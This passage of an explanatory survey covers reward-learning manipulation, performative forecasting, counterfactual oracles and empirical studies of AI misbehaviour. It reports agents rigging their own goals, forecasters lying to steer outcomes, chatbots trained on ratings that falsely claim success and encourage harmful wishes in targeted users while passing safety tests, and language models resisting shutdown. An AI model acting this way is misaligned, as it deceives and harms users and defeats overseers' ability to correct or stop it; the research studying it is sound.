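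But neither parent proposed a goal like "one and a half times banker minus half of doctor". The theorem guarantees that such goals exist, but not that anyone wants them. The new process also gives every policy the same expected reward as the old one, so the agent's best policy doesn't change. In the chess case, the enlarged set includes odd environments where the coin would land heads if the agent left its goal alone and tails if it swapped. If these environments are assigned suitable goals, the process counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent still swaps and loses on purpose. So a proof that a process is uninfluenceable reassures a designer only if the environments are realistic and the goals assigned to them are the intended ones.

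### Giving up reward under every goal

Riggable processes allow something worse. Return to the child who knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor, and suppose that asking the mother now costs 1 point, whichever career the child ends up with:

| Goal | Reward for asking the mother | Reward for asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father earns one more point under either goal. But asking the mother makes the child a banker and asking the father makes it a doctor, so the child never compares the two options under the same goal. It compares 9 points for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother. The paper calls this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means following one policy when another would certainly have earned more under every reward function the agent might learn.

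The paper's Proposition 6 shows that an agent with an unriggable process never does this. Suppose one policy is certain to beat another under every candidate goal. For each goal, pick a number below every reward the better policy could earn and above every reward the worse one could earn. If the process is unriggable, the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each goal is, is the same for both policies. The better policy's expected reward is above that average and the worse one's is below it, so the agent would not choose the worse one. This argument doesn't apply to the chess agent because an honest player might win or lose, so neither of the agent's options is certain to beat the other under both goals.

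By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two old functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. The one-point penalty for asking the mother is a relabelling of this kind. Without the penalty, the child rigs its goal but sacrifices nothing, since R_B gives 10 and R_D gives 1 whichever parent it asks.

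The general proof follows the same pattern. If a process is riggable, there is a last point where two actions lead to different expected goals. One can then choose the rewards so that the first action gives one point less than the second under every goal, but leads to a goal that yields more overall. The theorem shows that a designer cannot rule out wasted reward by looking at how answers select goals, because the same process may be harmless with one set of rewards and wasteful with another. It doesn't show that every riggable agent wastes reward in practice.

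### The gridworld experiment

The paper also tests these predictions in a small simulated world. The agent starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. One square to the north is a pile of money, which is worth 10 to a banker, and one square to the south is a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The agent learns its goal from the first parent whose square it enters, and until then it gives each goal a probability of 1/2.

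The agent learns a policy by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to from each state. The experiment compares this standard agent with one whose goal is whatever its mother would have said, and runs the learning 1,000 times for each set-up. The rewards below are for the best policy of each agent, scored by the goal the mother would have given:

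| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's true reward | Comparison agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but both the same | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

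When the mother is certain to say banker, the comparison agent walks straight to the money. The standard agent spends four extra turns visiting its mother, because only her actual answer makes the banker goal certain. Going straight to the money would have been 0.4 better under either goal, so this is a case of certain sacrifice.

When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent behaves like the agent that avoided hearing "cake". It asks nobody, so it keeps a weight of one half on the banker goal and values the money at 5. After subtracting 0.1 for the one turn it takes, it estimates its reward at 4.9. Under the doctor goal, which both parents would have given it, the money is worth nothing and its reward is −0.1. An engineer who monitored only the agents' own estimates, 4.9 for the standard agent and 0.9 for the comparison agent, would conclude that the standard agent was doing much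 better.

When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer, and it calculates that this earns 5.2. The parents agree half the time, and its true average reward is then also 5.2. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and loses 0.3 for the turns it takes. Its true average reward across both cases is 2.45.

That last comparison depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father were the authority, the standard agent would earn 5.2, and the comparison agent, which goes to the mother, would earn only 2.25. The refusal to ask is stronger evidence of a fault, because in that case the agent goes against both parents. The world has only 36 states, and all of these figures can be worked out by hand, but the simulation also shows that an ordinary learning algorithm arrives at these policies without being programmed to manipulate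 its goal.

The paper concludes that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, which is a problem for designers who want to keep correcting the agent as it works. To make the process uninfluenceable, they must settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tries to keep the corrections without giving the agent an incentive to block them. The agent chooses each action by the reward it predicts it would get if it could block corrections without losing reward, and it doesn't plan beyond that action, so actually blocking them gains it nothing. Hudson reports that such goals led agents to accept corrections in gridworlds, and led language models to do so when the goals were given in a prompt.

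### When the agent changes what people want

The child in the gridworld can choose which parent to hear, but the parents' opinions are fixed. An agent that spends months recommending videos or giving advice, however, may well change what its user wants, and the user's later feedback will then reflect the agent's influence.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step, where each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's actions can change θ. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In this model, a person can judge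 an action good today and judge the same action bad next month.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts out disliking them and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every further one at +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

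Their Theorem 1 generalises the example to cases with two reward functions, where one action irreversibly switches the person from the first to the second. If the average long-run reward after the switch can exceed the best available without it, then an agent that maximises the person's scores as they come in has an incentive to make the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is the same manipulation incentive, with time in place of probability. The switch may lose some reward once, but it gains reward at every later step, so the total gain always exceeds the loss over a long enough future.

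Shortening the agent's horizon removes some of these incentives but exposes others. Misleading headlines attract clicks now but reduce trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will use them, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
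|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock people into old views or make them miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the agent | The agent cannot help anyone improve on that development, and may still influence them badly |
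| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the agent must leave its development unchanged | Often the agent can do nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the agent is less capable |
| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could reach | Often the agent can do nothing |

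One possible remedy for a riggable process is the initial-reward objective, which sets the agent's goal from facts about the person at the start. This makes it uninfluenceable, as *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines the term, so the agent gains nothing by trying to change its own goal. But it can still have reasons to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life at −10 per step, but the agent keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

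ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is the most cautious of the eight. A policy is acceptable only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The agent then picks an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy can beat on one reward function without doing worse on another. This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. But the original Bob objects to any conspiracy theory, so in his case the agent's only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

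Carroll and colleagues do not think a better formula would settle the matter, because people's intuitions depend on details that the model omits. The numbers that describe Bob could equally describe someone who hates exercise until a friend gets them to take it up, and many people would approve of what the friend did. The rewards and probabilities therefore do not always determine whether influence is acceptable. Designers must either restrict the agent to what everyone would welcome, and accept that it will often do nothing, or make a moral judgement about which changes in a person are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues find the same problem in current training methods, including training chatbots on human ratings, which they compare to final reward.

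Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples, with numbers chosen to make each objective fail. These examples show that no objective on the list is safe everywhere, but not how often any of them would fail with real people. The model also cannot directly express preferences about influence itself, such as a wish to be persuaded by argument and not by flattery. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions that judge the change from one θ to another might better capture whether influence is legitimate, though two versions of a person could disagree about that too.

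Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes ParetoUD's tendency to fall back on inaction as a sign that caution is not enough without a view about how to evaluate changes in preference. Since systems inevitably shape their users, it proposes governing that influence responsibly instead of trying to guarantee neutrality. The difficulty is then to decide which influence is responsible. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a society whose norms change, and adds that flattery can help a misaligned system hide its faults, which also makes the feedback people use to correct the system less informative.

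Even changes that no agent set out to cause are hard to classify. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that some participants who gave moral judgements over several sessions considered fewer features of each case as time went on. A designer should prefer their earlier answers if they had stopped thinking carefully, but their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them.

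## What happens when the agent is paid for its predictions?

An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts may be able to influence the events that determine its reward, even if forecasting is its only task. AI researchers call agents that only make forecasts "oracles" and have proposed them as a safer alternative to agents that act.

Designers usually pay forecasters by a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by stating its true probability. A common example is the quadratic score. If q is the stated probability of an event, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the forecaster receives

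$$1 - (x - q)^2$$

If the true probability is p, the expected score is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is the expected loss from misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster that thinks rain has an even chance therefore reports 0.5 and expects a reward of 0.75.

The term p(1 − p) measures how hard the event is to predict. A forecaster can't reduce this term by stating a different number, but can do so by changing the event. Moving an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and then forecasting it honestly raises the average reward by 0.16, to 0.91. Scoring rules were not designed for this situation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event.

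### Why near-certain events pay best

Every proper scoring rule has this feature. For any fixed forecast, the expected score is pV_1 + (1 − p)V_0, which is a straight line when plotted against p. An honest forecaster gets the highest of these lines at each value of p, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. For the quadratic score, the edge looks like this:

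| True probability | Expected score of an honest forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 or 0 | 1 |

A convex curve is highest at one end of any range, so a forecaster that can set the probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9 does best at one of those limits. Under the quadratic score, it chooses 0.9.

The same curve gives forecasters a reason to do research. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and can run a study that is equally likely to move its estimate to 0.1 or 0.9. The study raises its expected score to 0.91, the same as forcing the event's probability to 0.9 would. A designer can tilt the curve so that one outcome scores higher than the other, but cannot make it flat, because a rule that strictly rewards honesty must have a strictly convex curve.

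### Acting on the world

A forecaster can influence an event by acting on the world or by issuing a forecast that changes what other people do. If it acts after submitting its forecast, the manipulation incentive d(V_1 − V_0) applies directly. Under the quadratic score, V_1 − V_0 is 2q − 1, where q is the stated probability. A forecaster that has stated 0.5 therefore gains nothing by moving the event, while one that has stated 0.9 raises its expected score by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if it moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Stating 0.9 instead of 0.5 would have lowered its expected score by 0.16 if it had left the event alone, so its net gain is 0.16, the same as before.

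Gamblers have the same incentive, and French police are investigating a suspected case from April 2026. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, offered contracts on the highest temperature in Paris each day and settled them using an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The Straits Times reported in *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* that the temperature recorded there jumped by about 4 degrees on the evening of 6 April. On 15 April it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes. The contracts for those two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual volume.

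*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported winnings of $14,000 from the first temperature jump and $20,000 from the second. *Polymarket* (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, 2026), an article in a Greek newspaper, attributed the combined $34,000 to a single user and noted that no neighbouring station had recorded either jump. Some weather enthusiasts suspected a battery-powered hairdryer, but in late April the cause was still unconfirmed. If someone did warm the sensor, they made the airport's weather record false but could still win the bet, because the contract paid out on the station's reading rather than the actual temperature in Paris.

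The French weather service filed a complaint with the airport police. According to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, tampering with an automated data system carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Polymarket didn't reverse the payouts, but on 19 April it began settling its Paris contracts with data from another airport, Le Bourget. Critics pointed out that the bets still relied on a single source of data. A new sensor may be harder to reach, but gamblers have as much to gain from tampering with it as they did with the old one.

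Gamblers can also pressure the people who report events. The Straits Times reported an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for ways to pay forecasters that would never reward a harmful act. In one of their examples, a company runs an internal market on whether a product will be released, which may give employees a reason to sabotage the product. They call a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no incentive to act against the interests of whoever is paying them, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

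A simple rule of this kind adds a bonus of 1 to the quadratic score if the product is released. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty is still optimal. V_1 − V_0 is now 2q, which is never negative, so the employee never gains from sabotage, whatever their forecast.

The protection is expensive. In the example, it doubles the most the company could pay one forecaster, from 1 to 2, and the company has to offer the bonus to everyone who could sabotage the product. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned scheme must, in the worst case, pay roughly n times as much as a scheme without the protection. The company also has to know which outcome it wants, because the bonus encourages employees to release even a faulty product that the company would rather delay.

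### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecaster that can't act on the world at all may still influence it through its forecasts. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if making it changes the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so if the AI states a probability of q, the actual probability becomes

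$$f(q) = q - \tfrac{3}{2}(q - 0.1)(q - 0.6)(q - 0.9)$$

A forecast is a *fixed point*, or self-fulfilling, if stating it makes it accurate, so that f(q) = q. This bank has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic score, the AI can expect the following:

| Stated chance of a run | Actual chance once readers respond | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.922 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
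| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.946 |

The honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 earn the AI the same reward, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably collapses after the second. The AI earns the most by announcing that a run is certain, which is false and makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

Small exaggerations usually raise a forecaster's expected score. If the forecaster moves away from an honest forecast by a small amount e, the penalty for inaccuracy is proportional to e², but the gain from making the event more predictable is proportional to e, so the gain is larger when e is small enough. The exceptions are when the forecast has no influence at that point or the event is exactly as likely as not. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules. If the effect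 of forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

This happens even when people respond weakly. Suppose 0.7 is the only self-fulfilling forecast, and raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the actual probability by 2. The best forecast is then about 0.77, and the actual probability becomes 0.71. If people respond twice as strongly, the best forecast is 1, while the actual probability is only 0.82. In simulations of 948 randomly generated environments with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

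For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast q, and let L be the most that the actual probability can move per unit of change in the forecast. The error of the best forecast is then limited by

$$|q - f(q)| \le L\,\frac{|G'(q)|}{G''(q)}$$

where G′ is the slope of the score curve and G″ measures how sharply it bends. The slope determines how much the forecaster gains by moving the event, and the bend determines how much it loses by being wrong. An exponential scoring rule can keep the ratio small everywhere.

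Its drawback is that it rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this unevenness. An AI trained on the rule might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. The forecaster also still prefers either the highest or the lowest fixed point, depending on the rule, so the newspaper would have to choose a rule that favours 0.1. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

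A forecaster can also reach a fixed point without choosing it for its score, by repeatedly updating its forecast to match how people responded to the previous one. If the newspaper's AI starts with a forecast of 0.5, people's response makes the actual probability 0.476. The AI forecasts that next, and its forecasts gradually fall to 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, they rise to 0.9. The final forecast is honest in both cases, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

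In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation. He adds audits to the standard model of two-outcome forecasts and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that deters manipulation in the extended model.

### A separate forecast for each decision

Sometimes no single forecast can match the true probability, because the forecast changes it. In a pandemic example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above 1/2 therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. The forecaster can instead give a *conditional forecast* for each decision, predicting many infections without distancing and few with it. These forecasts can be correct whatever the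 policymakers decide, as long as the forecasts affect infections only through that decision.

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive, however, because a forecaster can lie about a decision's outcome so that nobody takes it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90% chance of dying, or 20% if they receive extra care. The unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk is above 70%. Under the quadratic score, the best single forecast is exactly 70%, which is too low to trigger the extra care. The patients' risk therefore stays at 90%, and the forecaster expects to earn 0.87.

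With conditional forecasts, the forecaster predicts the risk with and without extra care, and staff choose the option with the lower forecast risk. If it honestly forecasts 90% without extra care and 20% with it, patients get the care and the forecaster earns 0.84. But if it falsely forecasts 95% with extra care, patients don't get the care, and the forecaster earns 0.91 for its accurate forecast of 90%. Nobody can check the false forecast, because no patient received the care.

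Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest conditional forecasts if the decision may respond to them in any way. Their first solution is for a decision-maker who always chooses the option that the forecasts suggest is best. The forecaster is paid the value of the result, plus a smaller bonus for accuracy. At the hospital, it might get 1 if the patient survives, plus half of its quadratic score in either case. An honest forecast then earns 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22 on average, and the false forecast earns 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555.

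This requires the hospital to assign a number to every result it cares about. It must also know a minimum difference in expected value between any two decisions, so that it can keep the accuracy bonus smaller than that difference. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies the same basic arrangement, in which an expert recommends an action and forecasts its results. Hudson objects that people often can't quantify their values in this way, and that the outcome may change what they value or their ability to report it.

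Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to subtract the event's difficulty from the penalty. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster's expected penalty is p(1 − p) for difficulty plus (p − q)² for inaccuracy. If the designer can estimate and subtract the first term, an honest forecaster expects the same score for every event and gains nothing by making one more predictable. But this requires at least two observed outcomes for each decision that people take. A hospital with many similar patients could collect them, but a question about whether a war will start this year has only one outcome. The forecaster also no longer gains by lying about decisions that people don't take, but it isn't penalized for doing so.

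### Making forecasters compete

Hudson has two or more forecasters compete instead. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's:

$$S_A = s(q_A) - s(q_B)$$

Here s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, such as the quadratic score. An event that is easier to predict raises both scores, so the gain cancels out. For each decision, the hospital must also believe the more favourable forecast, here the one with the lower risk of death.

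Suppose both forecasters falsely say the risk with extra care is 95%. No patient gets the care, and each forecaster scores 0. But if one switches to the true 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the honest forecaster scores 0.5625 more than its rival. The shared lie therefore isn't stable. Hudson proves that under this scheme, every stable set of forecasts leads to the decision the hospital would prefer if it knew the truth. He also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes and forecasters symmetrically, only zero-sum ones can do this, so designers are unlikely to get the right incentive by accident.

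The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. The hospital must also be willing to ignore the less favourable forecast whenever the two disagree. If its preferences meet a standard consistency condition, it can average the two forecasts instead. With three or more forecasters, averaging works only if they can coordinate. As with the estimate of difficulty, forecasters have only a weak incentive to be honest about decisions that nobody takes.

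Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, tests the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. He trained small models so that they could learn how their forecasts affected the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. Training on two different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and it worked faster than training in which forecasts had no influence.

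Joint scoring doesn't prevent manipulation by forecasters who make different forecasts and can then influence the event. If A forecasts 0.9 and B forecasts 0.2, then under the quadratic score V_1 − V_0 for A is 2(0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4, so A gains by causing the event and B gains by preventing it. They have in effect bet against each other, which gives them the same incentive as the gamblers in Paris.

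### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, take a different approach. They assume the worst about the oracle, which is extremely intelligent and knows an answer that would persuade people to release it. Its reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o)$$

where F is the quantity the oracle has to forecast, o is its answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E is the indicator of an *erasure*, a rare event in which an automatic system hides the answer from everyone. The system then waits for the true value of F and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read what it said.

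The oracle therefore gets no reward for any answer that people read. Its best answer is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer, in which case the answer can't influence F. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a *counterfactual oracle*. If the hospital's patients got no extra care during an erasure, the oracle would forecast a 90% chance of death. Staff who read the forecast would then give the extra care, which would make the forecast too high. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want warnings to work like this, because a warning is most useful if it helps to prevent what it predicts.

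The design is less useful when people want to know what will happen after they read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts, but not for those that people read. For example, the network forecast 6 for a company that would have made 6 if nobody had read the forecast, and the actual profit was 7.8, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

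The oracle also learns only from erasures, when the system hides its answer and scores it. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions produce only about 100 scored answers. Each question needs a result that the system can check without human help. If the question is whether a treatment works, for example, doctors must test the treatment when the answer is hidden. They can't ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen once people read the second one's answer.

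Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the scoring system and can influence the world only through its answers. An oracle that could affect F, the outcome it predicts, in some other way would still have a reason to make F predictable when its answer is erased. The 2019 paper *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* makes a narrower claim about the benefit, concluding that the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts disappears because the oracle's reward no longer depends on the world in which people read its answer.

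Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but people read every answer, so forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. If the oracle names the share that will rise most next week, for example, investors may buy it for that reason. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

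*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that chooses each answer by planning in an imagined world where its answers are erased before anyone reads them. No real answers need to be hidden, so people can read everything the oracle says. Its forecasts then depend on how well it can model that imagined world.

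## Do trained AI systems behave this way?

Anyone could read the reward function of the gridworld agent that avoided asking its parents for a goal, but it is harder to know why a larger system acts as it does. Convincing evidence of reward manipulation must show that an agent changed an event and that it did so because of the reward that followed. Some experiments with small simulated learners show both, but experiments with language models usually show only one. A model may stop its own shutdown without any sign that it did so for reward, or it may pursue a high score without changing any event.

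### Learning systems that shift their own inputs

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning what its users like or by changing them until they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning systems do the latter.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that a learner responds to. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. For example, a recommender that optimises only for the next click doesn't take into account how today's articles change tomorrow's users, so the incentive to change them is present but hidden.

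Krueger and colleagues tested whether such an incentive stays hidden by having an agent play a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The designers want the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect.

Under ordinary training, it did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that cooperates gets higher rewards in later rounds, so the procedure copies it more often, even though no learner looks ahead. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating.

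The same thing happened in a forecasting task with two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other in the next round. Population-based training often produced forecasts above 0.5. Like the oracles that make events more predictable, these learners gave up accuracy in one round to make the next round easier to predict.

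Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, that also tests whether the later gain caused the cooperation. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment every round, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next, while the rules of the game stay the same. With swapping, cooperation fell almost to its level under ordinary training, although it remained as high as 20% in one set-up with few learners and frequent replacement.

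An agent can also cooperate by mistake. Krueger and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent to maximize only the current round's reward, without population-based training, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it often gets a good reward when it cooperates and credits its current move for a reward that the previous one earned. An observer could easily mistake this behavior for planning.

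Their last experiment used a simulated news service. Users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and they used the service more if they liked the top article. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster.

The main rival explanation is that better learners shift users more as a side effect, since every recommender in this simulated world shifts its users. To test this, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the ones from population-based training still caused more change. But context swapping did not work here, so this experiment lacks the causal evidence that the simple games provide. Later work by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) also found incentives to influence users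 in recommender systems.

### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings has a similar choice between serving its users and influencing how they rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on such ratings, with other language models playing the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, they collected conversations and retrained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated ones.

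One of the four settings studied by Williams and colleagues closely matches a conditional reward. A user asks for advice on whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If the simulated user goes ahead, they have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The event is the user's decision, and the chatbot's reward is higher if the user goes ahead. Training greatly increased how often users did so, partly because the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic, since most people's first experience of a harmful habit would not improve their opinion of a chatbot.

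In another setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking fails, but the user can't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This lie changes what the user believes about the booking, not the booking itself, so it is closer to a false record than to a manipulated event. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking.

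The most worrying result came from therapy-like conversations in which Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful wish. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share fell, so this result doesn't establish 2% as a threshold. The effect also appeared when the chatbot wasn't told that these users were gullible.

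Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model. Making safety data up to 75% of the training set did little to stop the harmful behaviour but made the chatbot look safer on those tests. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

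The users in these experiments were simulated, and they rewarded manipulation because the experimenters set them up to do so. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training does to a chatbot if some users reward manipulation, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the real people who evaluated their answers to factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower.

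The chatbot may have learned that certain replies suit certain users, without any notion of a rating. When Williams and colleagues let a chatbot reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence either way. But the ratings could have caused the behaviour during training even if the chatbot never tried to obtain them.

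### Shutdown experiments on language models

Shutdown experiments often show clearly that a model changed an event, but not how much reward it expected from either outcome, if it expected any.

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models avoid shutdown when it would interrupt their work. In the larger study that followed, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

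Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else.

Thorstad finds the initial rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also notes that this was one task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from a single model.

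In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the same explanation directly. They rebuilt the environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
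| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

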